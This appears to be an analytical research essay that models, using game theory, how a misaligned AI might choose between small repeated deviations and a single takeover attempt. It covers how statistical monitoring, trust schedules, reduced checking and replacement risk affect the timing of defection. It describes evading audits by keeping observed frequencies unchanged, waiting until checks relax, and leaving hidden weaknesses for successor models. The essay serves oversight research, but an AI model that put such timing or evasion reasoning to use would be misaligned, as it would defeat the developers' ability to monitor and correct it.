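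The answer changes if the agent can reach the threshold by saving up. MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute, summarises a talk in which the mathematician Bernhard von Stengel described someone who steals nuclear material in stages and gets the highest reward on completing the target amount. Suppose the target is 100 units, and the agent gets nothing until it has them all. With *c* = 100 and *r* = 0.01, its best size is again 1, so it needs 100 periods and has a 37 percent chance of finishing before detection. Allowing for the delay, the plan is worth about 13.5 percent of the prize, which is better than any single attempt with a chance of success below 13.5 percent. If the target were 200 units, the plan would be worth less than 2 percent of the prize. A threshold favours sudden defection only if partial progress cannot be saved up or the target is too large to reach slowly.

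Nuclear inspectors have to guard against both patterns. According to FDD (2017), a Washington think tank, the International Atomic Energy Agency evaluated its own inspections in 2000 in two parts. One part concerned whether a state had diverted a significant quantity of material over a period, usually a year, and the other whether an abrupt diversion had taken place. In practice the agency gave more weight to the first. For slow diversion, *Game-Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy* supports testing the cumulative amount of missing material, which is the inspector's equilibrium strategy if the date of detection doesn't matter and the operator has to fix its plan in advance.

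Diminishing returns can apply to the total gain as well as to each deviation. Suppose an agent values a total gain at its square root. It would value a one-in-ten chance of gaining 1,000 the same as a certain gain of 10, while an agent without diminishing returns would value that chance the same as a certain gain of 100. An easily satisfied agent therefore has less reason to gamble on a takeover.

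### Which aims have which shape

Nobody knows what a misaligned AI would want, so matching aims to payoff curves is speculative. An AI that wanted money, computing time, less work or answers slanted towards some cause would probably gain about as much from the hundredth unit as from the first. These aims favour small, repeated deviations, at least when the AI has no chance to take a great deal at once.

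An escape that developers can reverse may be worth nothing to an AI that wants permanent freedom from retraining or shutdown, which favours a single attempt. However, the AI might first spend a long time collecting permissions or computing resources, and this preparation would look like gradual exploitation.

If an AI has modest aims, such as finishing one project or preserving one copy of itself, its returns from pursuing them diminish sharply, and honest work might already give it most of what it wants. An AI that wants as much as possible of something that competes with human uses of resources has the strongest reason to keep its record clean and wait, because lasting control is worth far more to it than anything it could take while people still supervised it.

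An AI's aim alone does not determine whether it will make one large deviation or many small ones. An AI that wants money might take small sums if it handles invoices and one large sum if it controls a bank's transfers.

### Proof and pooled records

The advantage of small deviations depends on detection being statistical. Suppose every unit taken also has a 2 percent chance of leaving proof. In the running example, the best size is still 1, but the total gain falls from 50 to 25. More importantly, the total can no longer exceed 50, however patient the agent is. Ten deviations of 0.1 are about as likely to leave proof as one deviation of 1, so an agent can't escape this risk by taking less at a time.

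If an audit's chance of producing proof does not depend on the size of the act, the agent has a reason to make each act larger. With a 3 percent chance per act, the best size doubles to 2, and the agent's expected total gain again falls to 25, half of what it would be without the audit.

Overseers of AI systems have an advantage over most employers because many copies of the same model can work at once. If the copies share their aims, evidence about one also applies to the others. Suppose 10,000 copies each do 100 tasks a day. Overseers would need about five years of one copy's record to establish that its failure rate had risen from 2 to 2.1 percent. They would need less than five hours of the pooled record, and the copies would add about 183 failures in total during that time. If overseers judged each copy separately, each could add that many, or 1.8 million in all.

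Pooling multiplies both the gain per period and the chance of detection by the number of copies, *n*. The best size for each copy becomes √(*rc*/*n*), and the copies' combined gain becomes ½√(*nc*/*r*). For 10,000 copies in the running example, the combined gain is 5,000, compared with 500,000 if overseers judged each copy on its own record. An AI that can expect only 5,000 from gradual exploitation would accept a much riskier single attempt than one that can expect 500,000. Closer statistical monitoring could therefore push some agents from gradual exploitation towards sudden defection.

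Pooling averages out chance variation but doesn't correct a wrong estimate of the honest failure rate. If the tasks became slightly harder and an honest model's failure rate rose to 2.1 percent, an overseer relying on the pooled record would wrongly judge the model dishonest in the same five hours. Vong shows that this kind of error can destroy an honest reputation. A larger record only speeds this up. An overseer with a million results a day is therefore limited less by the number of results than by how well it knows the honest rate.

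### Tests with a limit on false alarms

An ordinary statistical test assumes the data don't respond to it. *Chapter 51 Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) extends testing to a game in which the other side chooses its violations knowing that an inspector will look for them. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to relationships that never end. The players agree how often each will take each action, watch whether the actual frequencies match, and permanently stop cooperating once they have enough evidence that someone has deviated. Anti-doping authorities similarly track an athlete's biological measurements over time and impose sanctions once clean behaviour becomes sufficiently unlikely.

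In the first version of the test, each player has a running score. After every action, the others multiply the score by the action's frequency in the player's past behaviour (slightly smoothed) and divide it by the agreed frequency. An honest player's score tends not to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1 percent, even in an endless game. The score of a player who keeps deviating eventually grows without limit. Capitaine and colleagues prove that the average time to detect a deviation of at least *ε* is no more than

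10 ln(1/*γ*)/*ε*² + a constant/*ε*⁵,

where *γ* is the permitted chance of a false alarm. With *γ* at 1 percent and *ε* at 0.1, the first term is about 4,600 rounds. The second term isn't inverse-square and dominates for very small deviations, but this is a guarantee about the worst case and actual detection may be much faster.

Deviations smaller than *ε* may escape detection indefinitely. Capitaine and colleagues consider this acceptable because such deviations raise a player's average payoff by at most *ε*, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is compatible with the finding that small deviations do the most total damage. In the steady-gain model, as the agent becomes more patient, its total gain, ½√(*c*/*r*), grows without limit, while its average gain per period, ½√(*rc*), approaches zero. The average is a reasonable measure for a business partner who loses slightly on each transaction, but the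 total is what matters to an overseer whose AI is accumulating access.

The first version also covers only players who deviate in the same way every time. Its score depends on the player's whole history, so a long honest record can slow the detection of later deviations. The second version divides the game into batches and tests each one separately, so it can handle any pattern of deviation. However, every batch brings a new risk of a false alarm, so even honest players are certain to face punishment eventually. The batches also have to be very long. For two players with two actions each, keeping the gain from deviating below 0.1 requires about 1.1 million rounds per batch under the published formula.

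### When the overseer can only count

Both versions rely on a deviation changing how often the agent takes each action. *Marginal Reputation* (Luo and Wolitzky, 2025) studies agents who can deviate without changing those frequencies. In each period, the agent learns something the overseer doesn't and then acts. Later overseers see the actions but never what the agent knew.

One example is a chef who sees whether the day's fish is good before deciding how carefully to cook it. Customers want careful cooking when the fish is good, but care is wasted when it is bad. They learn how often the chef took care, but not on which days. If half the days are good, a chef who takes care only on good days has the same record as one who takes care only on bad days.

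The chef's reputation then depends on which days the chef would rather take care. If care takes more effort on bad days, a chef who is going to take care half the time would rather do it on good days. Customers can work this out, so the record is informative, and a patient chef can earn almost as much as if customers had seen everything. If care takes less effort on bad days, the chef would rather take care then, when it is useless. Customers who think they are probably dealing with a strategic chef then never trust the restaurant, no matter how good its record looks.

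The general condition is that the agent must prefer honest behaviour to every other behaviour that produces the same frequencies. A misaligned AI could fail this condition. Suppose an AI reviews changes to a company's code and rejects one in ten, and the company tracks only the rejection rate. If the AI wanted certain harmful changes to go through, it could approve them and reject harmless ones instead. This deviation might have large effects without changing the rejection rate, so the inverse-square rule would put no limit on it.

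Even when the condition holds, overseers learn slowly. For an agent that always behaves honestly, Luo and Wolitzky use a limit of 2 ln(1/*μ*)/*η*² on the expected number of periods in which overseers' predictions of what they will observe are off by more than *η*, where *μ* is the agent's initial reputation. With a reputation of 1 percent, the limit is about 920 periods for errors above 10 percentage points and 92,000 for errors above one point, since it again varies with the inverse square of the error size. Overseers must also think it unlikely that the agent is a careless type that produces the right frequencies at random.

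A small change in the agent's preferences can determine whether its record is informative. In another example, a prosecutor wants convictions regardless of guilt, and judges see past recommendations but never learn who was guilty. A patient prosecutor who even slightly prefers recommending conviction for the guilty over the innocent can build a reputation for informative recommendations. By analogy, a slight aversion to misreporting might make an AI's record meaningful if the AI were otherwise indifferent to which cases it reported correctly. Such an aversion would not be enough for an AI with a stronger reason to misreport.

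The overseer's other option is to find out what the agent knew. If the company later determined which code changes were harmful, even for a random sample, it could compare the AI's decisions with the right answers. Swapped rejections would show up as errors, and larger deviations would again be easier to detect.

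## How a good record earns more autonomy and a larger prize

An agent that does well usually gets more to do. A company might at first have a person approve every change an AI coding agent proposes, then let the agent merge routine changes itself, and later give it credentials for the systems its customers use. Each step increases what the agent could take or damage and lowers the chance that somebody stops it, and these two effects multiply. If wider permissions triple what the agent would gain from a betrayal, and lighter review cuts its chance of being stopped from 50 to 10 percent, its expected gain rises from 0.5 to 2.7 times the original prize. The agent's own good conduct raises the stakes here, whereas in Sobel's model they vary for outside reasons.

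### How long to wait

Suppose the prize grows by a factor *g* each period, the agent has probability *s* of reaching the next period without being retrained, retired or overtaken, and its discount factor is *δ*. If it waits one period, it gives up a prize of 1 now for a chance *s* of a prize of *g* next period, which is worth *gsδ* now. It therefore waits as long as *gsδ* is greater than 1.

If the survival probability *s* is 0.95 and the discount factor *δ* is 0.9, then *sδ* is 0.855, so the prize has to grow by more than 17 percent per period to keep the agent waiting. In the table, the prize's growth slows from 50 percent in the first month to zero in the sixth.

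| Month | Growth since last month | Prize | Value, seen from month 0, of striking now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 50% | 15 | 12.8 |
| 2 | 40% | 21 | 15.4 |
| 3 | 30% | 27.3 | 17.1 |
| 4 | 20% | 32.8 | 17.5 |
| 5 | 10% | 36 | 16.5 |
| 6 | 0% | 36 | 14.1 |

The agent strikes in month 4. The prize is still growing, but it will grow only 10 percent in the next month, and the agent needs 17 percent to keep waiting. If growth had stayed at 20 percent, it would have waited forever under this rule, so the date of the betrayal depends on when the agent's permissions stop expanding quickly.

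An agent can decide when to defect by comparing today only with the next period if growth never picks up again once it has slowed. But an agent that expects its access to grow fivefold in four months' time would wait through three months of no growth, because waiting is worth about 2.7 times as much as defecting now (5 × 0.855⁴). A temporary freeze on permissions might therefore not bring a betrayal forward, though a permanent one could.

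### Small stakes first

The obvious precaution is to start with little at stake. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) models two partners who are unsure of each other's motives, set the stakes of their relationship together, and can each cooperate or betray over time. A companion paper, *Starting Small and Commitment*, shows that well-meaning partners can cooperate by starting small, however pessimistic they are about each other at first. Intuitively, if the first stakes are small enough, a betrayal does very little harm.

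But a bad agent may not reveal itself while the stakes are small. It may wait for larger ones, depending on how fast the stakes rise. *Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) studies this in a game where the overseer sets the level of trust in each period, between 0 and 1, and a betrayal ends the relationship. At full trust, the agent earns 1 per period from honest work and *x* from a betrayal, and only the agent knows *x*. The agent prefers to wait another period if *gδ* is greater than 1 − 1/*x*. This condition is easier to meet than the simple waiting rule because the agent earns something while it waits.

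In *Screening for Mr. Good Bob*, a preliminary seminar draft, Kreps (2018) considers an agent that dislikes behaving well. If honest work at full trust lowers its payoff by 1 per period, the agent waits only if *gδ* is greater than 1 + 1/*x*. The table includes the survival probability in both conditions, with *sδ* at 0.855 as before, and gives the minimum growth in stakes needed to keep the agent waiting.

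| Gain from betrayal at full trust | Honest work earns the agent 1 | Honest work earns it nothing | Honest work costs it 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 17% | 29% |
| 20 | 11% | 17% | 23% |
| 100 | 16% | 17% | 18% |

The agents with the most to gain from betrayal defect first in a group that benefits from honest work, but last in a group that finds it a burden. An AI system with large ambitions might well see its assigned work as a burden. Gradually raising the stakes would then expose the systems with modest aims and leave the most dangerous ones in place with a good record.

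When the overseer knows roughly what it faces, starting small can work very well. In one of Kreps's examples, the agent has an even chance of being bad, a betrayal at full trust gains the agent 3 and costs the overseer 7, and the discount factor is 0.9. Full trust from the start is worth 1.5 to the overseer, where 1 is the value of one period of honest service. The best schedule starts at 21 percent of full trust and grows by 48 percent per period. A bad agent then gains nothing by waiting, and if it betrays at once, as Kreps assumes, the overseer's expected total rises to about 3.2. With two kinds of bad agent, the best schedule is a compromise that isn't ideal for either kind.

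The example also requires the overseer to stick to the schedule, which is hard. If every bad agent would strike in the first period, an agent that behaves well in that period must be good, so the overseer would rather move straight to full trust than keep the stakes low. Bad agents that foresee this will behave well for one period and strike in the next, so good behavior in the first period no longer shows that an agent is good.

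Hua and Watson therefore look for plans that the overseer would never want to speed up or stall partway through. When decisions are frequent, only one pattern is left. Trust rises gradually, and the bad agents betray one after another, starting with those that have the most to gain. Their equations imply that the level of trust at any moment is

*q*^(1 + *rc*),

where *q* is the overseer's current probability that the agent is good, *r* is the yearly discount rate and *c* is the overseer's loss from a betrayal at full trust, measured in years of honest service. ("Good" here means that the agent would gain too little from betrayal ever to attempt it.) With a discount rate of 10 percent and a loss worth one year of service, an agent with a 50 percent reputation gets 47 percent of full trust. If the loss is worth ten years, it gets 25 percent. If the loss is worth a hundred years, even a 90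 percent reputation earns only 31 percent.

I don't expect many AI developers to keep to a schedule like that last one. A developer whose competitors give their models wide access has a strong reason to skip ahead after a few good months, and a patient bad agent would be waiting for that.

Laboratory evidence suggests that people behave well at low stakes partly to reach higher ones. Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021), in *Building trust*, had 684 students play repeated games in which one player chose no, low, medium or high trust and the other could repay it or keep the money. In the first round of the baseline version, participants repaid low trust 59 percent of the time, medium trust 29 percent and high trust 24 percent. In theory, an untrustworthy player in this game sometimes repays low trust but always keeps the money when trusted with more.

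The option to start small also lowered joint gains in the baseline version. Pairs achieved 33 percent of the possible gains when low and medium trust were available, compared with 46 percent when they could choose only high trust or none. The option raised joint gains when cooperation was worth less and three of the eight potential partners were computers programmed to default every time. In that version, pairs achieved 13 percent with the option and about 1 percent without it.

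Partners can also leave too much for later. In *Building rational cooperation on their own*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2018) let pairs divide a fixed total stake between two rounds of a game where each player could cooperate or defect. Joint earnings were highest when about 60 percent of the stake was in the second round. Their explanation is that a larger second round encourages cooperation in the first but makes defection in the second more tempting.

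### Trust as fewer checks

The discussion so far has assumed that the overseer sees every betrayal as the stakes grow. But a good record also leads people to check less often. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han et al., 2025) defines trust as this reduction in checking. In its model, two players play about 50 rounds. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets *T* and the cooperator gets *S*. Checking what the other player did reduces a player's payoff by *ε*.

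One strategy, trust-based cooperation, checks its partner's action every round until the partner's cooperative acts outnumber its defections by a threshold *θ*. After that, it cooperates and checks each round only with probability *p*. If a check reveals a defection, it goes back to checking every round and copying the partner's last action. A second strategy, trust-based defection, exploits the first by cooperating until the threshold is reached and defecting in every round from then on.

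If *m* rounds remain after the threshold, the expected number of defections, including the one that a check catches, is

*n* = (1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*) / *p*.

With a threshold of 3, 47 rounds remain. At a checking rate of 10 percent, the betrayer defects about 9.9 times. Perret and colleagues use rates of 25 and 4 percent, which give about 4 and 21 defections. Over the whole game, the two players' payoffs are

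- for the betrayer, *θ*(1 − *ε*) + *Tn*
- for the truster, *θ*(1 − *ε*) + *Sn* − *ε*(*m* − *n*).

The paper divides both totals by the number of rounds to get averages. With *T* = 1.5, *S* = −0.5, *ε* = 0.25 and the 10 percent checking rate, the betrayer gets about 17 and the truster about −12. The truster loses only about 5 from the defections and another 9 from checking every round afterwards.

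Betrayal is a poor choice for the agent in this example, because it could have earned about 47 by cooperating for the remaining rounds. Betrayal would be worthwhile only if *T* were above 4.7, well outside the range of 0 to 2 that Perret and colleagues consider. But if the checking rate fell to 4 percent, a *T* of 2.2 would be enough. Wider permissions raise *T*, and lighter checking lowers the *T* at which betrayal becomes worthwhile, so giving an agent both can make betrayal its better option without any change in its aims.

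Perret and colleagues ask whether trust would spread in a population where players copy whoever is doing better. They calculate how common each of five strategies would become among 100 players. Besides the two trust-based strategies, these are always cooperating, always defecting, and tit-for-tat, which checks every round and copies the partner's last act. Checking reduces a player's payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, where defection is always tempting, trust-based cooperation is the most common strategy when this reduction is moderate, and constant defection is the most common when it is large. Adding the two trust-based strategies increases cooperation at every size of reduction they study, even though one of the two is designed only to exploit the other.

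The benefit is smaller in games where defection is less tempting. In coordination games, it appears only if players sometimes defect by mistake. A truster misses most of these mistakes because it usually isn't checking, whereas two tit-for-tat players can retaliate against each other many times after a single mistake. Cutting the rate of checking from 25 to 4 percent increases cooperation in the milder games but reduces it in the prisoner's dilemma.

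Perret and colleagues compare trust-based defection to scheming, since both involve cooperating until an auditor or developer relaxes oversight. They suggest fitting their model to experiments in which one team tries to get an AI's sabotage past another team's safeguards. The comparison is useful, but their betrayer is cruder than a capable schemer would be. It has to know the threshold at which checks become rare, and it defects as soon as it reaches that threshold because the stakes never grow. A schemer facing a growing prize would keep cooperating past that point.

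The model also produces a pattern between sudden defection and gradual exploitation. The agent betrays the overseer about ten times and does not need noise to hide the betrayals, even though any one of them would be conclusive evidence if the overseer looked at it.

### Delegating work to AI systems

AI companies are extending this kind of trust quickly. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work. Claude's judgement about research has also improved. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, its choice of next step at difficult points in research matched the human researcher's choice 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent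 in April 2026.

A rise from 1 to 26 percent in six months is growth of about 72 percent a month, far above the 17 percent that kept the agent waiting in the earlier example. That pace can't last, because the share would reach 100 percent within three months. The share of work that an AI leads is only a rough guide to what it could gain from a betrayal, and the value of that work could keep rising after the share levels off. Still, a clean record during such rapid growth is weak evidence that an AI is trustworthy, because a patient misaligned agent would have had strong reason to wait.

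Companies also face pressure to check less of an AI's work. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Any company in that position can work faster by reviewing a smaller share of the AI's output, and a long run of good results makes that easy to justify.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, propose explicitly tying an AI agent's autonomy to its reputation, which they call "graduated authority." An agent with little trust would face mandatory oversight and limits on the value of its transactions, while one with a high reputation would work with minimal intervention. For routine tasks whose effects are easy to reverse, a reputation score above some threshold could earn an agent standing permissions. The researchers argue that this gives agents an incentive to be reliable, because a damaged reputation would limit their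 later earnings.

That incentive works on an agent that expects to need its reputation later. An agent that is waiting to defect can treat a published threshold as a target, like the *θ* in the model of reduced checking. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that an agent could also inflate its score by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. They suggest replacing the single score with separate credentials for particular skills, so that a record in translating documents, for example, wouldn't earn access to a payment system.

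Their proposal for high-stakes work does more to limit the prize. In areas such as healthcare and critical infrastructure, an agent would get access only when a task needed it and only until the task ended, with a person's approval where appropriate. A good reputation alone would not be enough. If the permissions do expire, the agent can't accumulate them, so the most it can take at any time depends on its current task, not the length of its record. The prize then grows slowly or not at all, which removes the main reason to wait. A bad agent would have to strike while the stakes were limited or keep doing honest work.

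## How patience and the risk of replacement set the date

An agent may have reason to wait even if the prize never grows, because its chance of success may be growing. An AI that would almost certainly fail to escape its developer's control this year might have a 50% chance in two years, once it is more capable and people rely on it more. But its developer might retrain or retire it before then.

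### When to make a single attempt

Suppose the agent can make only one attempt, which would succeed with probability *P* if it acted now. Success is worth 1 to the agent, and both failure and replacement are worth 0. The agent discounts a later success at a yearly rate *k*, the sum of its time preference (how much it prefers sooner to later) and its replacement risk. A time preference of 0.1 corresponds to a yearly discount factor of roughly 0.9, and a replacement risk of 1 means that an agent lasts a year on average.

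Waiting pays as long as *P* grows faster than *k*, so the agent acts when the growth rate of *P* falls to *k*. It has to fall eventually, because no probability can exceed 100 percent. On a standard S-shaped curve, growth slows in proportion to the room that is left. If the initial rate is 2 per year, the growth rate is 2(1 − *P*), and the agent acts when

*P* = 1 − *k*/2.

The table starts from a 1 percent chance of success. Its last column gives the value of the whole plan at the start, as a percentage of the value of certain success.

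| *k* per year | Chance of success when the agent acts | Wait | Value of the plan at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 2.8 years | 18% |
| 1 | 50% | 2.3 years | 5% |
| 1.5 | 25% | 1.7 years | 1.8% |
| 2 or more | 1% | none | 1% |

Raising *k* from 0.5 to 1.5 moves the attempt only about 13 months earlier, but lowers the chance of success from 75 to 25 percent because that chance would have grown most during those months.

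If *k* consists entirely of replacement risk, most of these agents are replaced before their date arrives and never act. This happens to 76 percent of agents at a rate of 0.5 and 93 percent at a rate of 1.5. But if every new version is also misaligned, and the chance of success depends on the general state of AI, whichever version is in place when that chance reaches 25 percent will act. In this case, fast replacement makes the attempt weaker but doesn't prevent it.

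A known retirement date affects the agent differently from a constant risk of replacement. With a *k* of 0.5, the agent would normally wait 2.8 years. If it learns that its developer will retire it after one year, it waits until just before then and acts with a 7 percent chance of success, because it has nothing to lose.

Faster progress makes an agent wait for a higher chance but reach it sooner. If the initial growth rate doubles to 4, an agent with a *k* of 1.5 waits for a 63 percent chance instead of 25 percent, but acts after 1.3 years instead of 1.7. If replacement also speeds up, so that *k* doubles too, the agent acts at 25 percent again, in half the original time.

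### What the agent has to lose

An agent that attacks with a 1 percent chance of success is a product of the assumption that failure costs it nothing. Suppose instead that failure is worth −*F*, and that honest work until replacement is worth *c* in total. An attempt today then beats never making one if *P* is greater than

*b* = (*F* + *c*) / (1 + *F*).

This break-even chance is 50 percent if failure is as bad as success is good (*F* = 1, *c* = 0), or if failure carries no extra penalty but honest work is worth half as much as success (*F* = 0, *c* = 0.5). An agent that can wait will wait past the break-even point, because its chance of success is still improving. It acts when 2*P*(1 − *P*) = *k*(*P* − *b*), which gives the following chances of success.

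| Break-even chance | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 1.5 | *k* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 25% | acts at once |
| 20% | 81% | 53% | 35% |
| 50% | 89% | 75% | 65% |
| 80% | 96% | 91% | 87% |

Patience matters much less once the agent has a lot to lose. The patient and hurried agents act at very different chances of success in the top row, but at chances within ten percentage points of each other in the bottom row. For an agent with a *k* of 1.5, raising the break-even chance from zero to 50 percent delays the attempt from 1.7 to 2.8 years.

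A failed takeover can also be better for the AI than being replaced, for instance if it leaves a copy of the AI running beyond its developer's reach. If such a failure were worth even a tenth as much as success, the agent with a *k* of 1.5 would act at once.

Carlsmith's 2024 essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* sets out the same considerations without the dates. In it, an AI compares its favourite takeover plan with the "best benign alternative", the best it could do without taking over. The comparison depends on how much the AI values that alternative, how much it wants what a takeover would bring (its ambition), how much it dislikes what it would have to do to take over (its inhibitions), how likely it is to succeed, and how much it would dislike a failed attempt.

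In a later version of the framework, from 2025, Carlsmith considers an employee who could steal about $10 million from her company. She has an even chance of getting away with it, and would spend her life on the run if she did. At those odds, the theft is worthwhile only if the value of the money, minus her dislike of lying and stealing and her dislike of being caught, is more than twice the value of keeping her job.

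Carlsmith mainly objects that classic arguments for AI takeover, such as Bostrom's, assume that takeover would be very easy. If success is nearly certain, the AI's aversion to failure no longer matters. If there are many routes to success, the AI can probably find one that its inhibitions allow. The decision then depends only on ambition, and a very slight preference for ruling the world is enough to motivate a takeover. In the model, an AI that could get 95 percent of what it wanted from honest work would still prefer a takeover that was certain to succeed, but not one with a 90 percent chance. Bostrom imagined an AI that takes over the world to make sure it has really made one paperclip, and Carlsmith thinks the silliness of the example shows how easy Bostrom assumed takeover would be.

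This seems right about AI systems that are only somewhat more capable than people, but less comforting about later ones. If an attack's chance of success keeps rising towards 100 percent, it eventually passes any break-even chance below that. An agent that was at first content with honest work will then attack once its odds are improving too slowly to justify more waiting.

### When the odds don't change

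*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) studies an agent whose takeover is certain to succeed and whose circumstances never change. Waiting can't improve its prospects, so it attacks at once or never. Suppose it earns 1 per period, has a discount factor of 0.99 and faces a 1 percent chance of shutdown per period. Cooperating is worth about 50 to it, and taking over is worth 99 minus its losses from the conflict, so it attacks if those losses are below about 49. With a discount factor of 0.9, it wouldn't attack even if the conflict caused no losses, because it would give up one period's earnings during the takeover and place little value on the later gains.

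Patience therefore causes an attack in Saklakov's model and delays one in the stopping model. The two results are consistent once time preference and replacement risk are separated, because a successful takeover ends the risk of replacement but doesn't change the agent's time preference. Suppose the agent earns the same per year before and after a takeover, and failure carries no extra penalty. With a time preference of 0.1 and a replacement risk of 0.4, its break-even chance of success is 20 percent and it acts at 81. Swapping the two numbers leaves *k* at 0.5 but raises the break-even chance to 80 percent, and the agent acts at 96. An agent that hurries because it expects to be replaced is therefore more dangerous than one that is simply impatient.

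An overseer who suspects the agent can also raise the risk of replacement. Saklakov argues that peace is unstable if the agent would lose nothing by taking over and both sides know it, because the overseer then has a reason to shut the agent down first.

### Does the payoff come soon enough?

The stopping model assumes that the agent wants something a takeover could bring it in time. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith asks when the payoff from good behaviour in training would arrive. An AI that only wanted its goals to survive into later rounds of training would have no reason to undermine its overseers, and might show its real aims once it reached those rounds. The worrying AI expects to escape the threat of modification altogether. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) had already made this expectation a condition for deceptive behaviour, and pointed out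 that an AI that wrongly expects an opportunity to defect may still behave deceptively.

An AI has no reason to scheme for a chance to escape if its goals expire before that chance comes. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that wants gold coins over the next six months but can't escape for at least a year. Carlsmith thinks discussions of scheming too readily assume AIs that don't care when things happen and would wait millions of years to control distant galaxies. Training an AI to maximise profit over a year doesn't obviously make it that patient. But if AI progress is fast, the wait may be short enough that even an AI with quite impatient goals has reason to scheme.

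The AI's goals also have to last. Carlsmith imagines that GPT-6 can't escape but that GPT-8, two years later, can. Behaving well may protect GPT-6's goals during its own training, but it won't give GPT-8 the same goals unless GPT-6 can influence how its successors are trained. Training might also change an AI's goals gradually, turning one that wants paperclips into one that wants blue paperclips, which the original AI would value somewhat less. If each month of training reduced the value of success by 5 percent, *k* would rise by about 0.6, and an agent that would have waited for a 75 percent chance of success would act at 44 percent.

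Even if a takeover succeeds, the AI might not gain much. A model from a second-tier company could survive until a general AI uprising, and stronger systems could then shut it out of the gains. An AI that wants just one paperclip, and could make a dozen now by ignoring what training rewards, has little reason to wait. But if it wants as many as possible and a takeover would allow 10^70, almost any chance of success would justify waiting.

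Limited evidence suggests that current models are more patient than people. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave language models a standard questionnaire of choices between smaller sums now and larger sums later. The models discounted the future three to eight times less steeply than people do. A reward loses half its value in about 77 days at the human rate and in more than 200 days at the models' rates.

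These results come mainly from small models, and the preference was unstable. When a question set a deadline, the main model studied, with 4 billion parameters, about half the time chose a reward that would arrive too late. Several frontier models got 95 to 100 percent of such questions right. Answers about hypothetical money don't show what a misaligned AI would want or how long it would wait for it. Taken at face value, the answers imply a time preference of roughly 0.4 to 1.1 per year. An AI that expects a year of service has a replacement risk of 1 per year, so its *k* would be between about 1.4 and 2.1, and in the basic model it would act at a 30 percent chance or less.

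### The case that an AI can't afford to wait

An AI with an unusual goal could lose everything by waiting. Its developer may apply a new alignment technique, switch to a better model or run out of money. Training could also change the AI's goal by accident. Carlsmith notes that when an AI always does what training rewards, training doesn't push it to keep its goal any more than to change it, so the goal might drift. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says the prospect of rival superintelligences could force a young AI into "premature action".

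If this is right, the first takeover attempt may come from a weaker AI than people expect, with a poor chance of success. That would be fairly good news, especially since a failed attempt could alert the overseers.

The main reply is that a successor may want the same things. Bostrom suggested that an AI might be indifferent to its own termination if it expected its programmers to give the next system a similar goal. It might even malfunction in a way that taught the engineers a false lesson and led them to trust the next system more.

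The stopping model can include this with a parameter *q*, the share of the value of success that the agent thinks remains when a successor replaces it and keeps waiting. Replacement then destroys only 1 − *q* of the value, so the agent's discount rate is its time preference plus (1 − *q*) times the replacement risk. With a time preference of 0.1 and a replacement risk of 1.4, the agent acts once its chance of success reaches 25 percent if *q* is zero, 60 percent if *q* is 0.5, and 88 percent if *q* is 0.9. Similar goals across generations could therefore remove most of the pressure to act early.

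Carlsmith expects GPT-6's values to be much closer to GPT-8's than to a typical person's, because the two models would share so much of their design and training data, and counts this among the more worrying possibilities. GPT-6 might leave a hidden weakness in some code for GPT-8 to use, without any agreement between them. Even if their goals differed, GPT-6 might do this in the hope that GPT-8 would share power in return. But GPT-8 might not exist yet when GPT-6 had to decide, and could later take the benefit without repaying it. Some theorists think very advanced AIs could still trust each other by predicting each other's reasoning, but Carlsmith doubts this would work for AIs only somewhat beyond human level.

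Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) is more sceptical that a successor would serve an earlier AI's goals. An AI that cares about its own survival or welfare gains nothing from a successor that is selfish in the same way. If misaligned goals are close to random draws from a wide range, two generations are unlikely to share one, and developers could make a match less likely by changing the training data between versions. An AI could try to align its successor with itself, but its developer has already failed at alignment, and the AI would have to do it in secret, perhaps while still unsure of its own values.

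### What a weak misaligned AI might prefer

Redwood Research illustrates the position of such an AI with a fictional model deployed in early 2028. It can't defeat its developer, so it mostly does its work, occasionally sabotages safety research and never attempts a takeover. A more capable misaligned model arrives that December and eventually takes over. The earlier model gets nothing from this unless its successor happens to share its goals or rewards it.

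An AI in that position might prefer a deal. The developer would put money into a foundation meant to further the AI's interests. In return, the AI would demonstrate its misalignment, stop its sabotage and help make later models safe. Redwood Research has such deals in mind for AIs with at most about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control of the future, directly or through a successor.

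The stopping model gives a rough estimate of what a developer would have to offer an agent to give up its takeover plan. An agent with a *k* of 1.5 values its plan at 1.8 percent of what certain success would be worth to it, so it should accept any offer it values more than that. If it sees only an even chance that the developer will deliver, the offer must be worth twice as much, or 3.6 percent. A more patient agent, with a *k* of 0.5, values its plan at 18 percent, so it would require a much larger offer.

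These are shares of what the AI would gain by taking over, which could be enormous. The AI would accept a much smaller share if it has diminishing returns to resources. If it values resources at their square root, a guaranteed 0.03 percent of them is worth as much to it as a 1.8 percent chance of getting them all. Redwood Research thinks even an AI without diminishing returns might find a deal worthwhile, because its help against later models could be valuable enough for people to offer a lot.

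Payment would probably have to wait until people could check whether the AI had done what it agreed to do. An AI with a time preference of 0.1 would want about 2.7 times as much if payment came after ten years, and one with a time preference of 1 would want about 22,000 times as much. The risk of replacement doesn't raise the price in this way unless the AI wants to be there to enjoy what it asked for, because a foundation can pay for that after the AI has been retired. A deal is therefore a good option for an AI that is in a hurry only because it expects to be replaced, but not for one that is simply impatient.

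### Patience pulls in two directions

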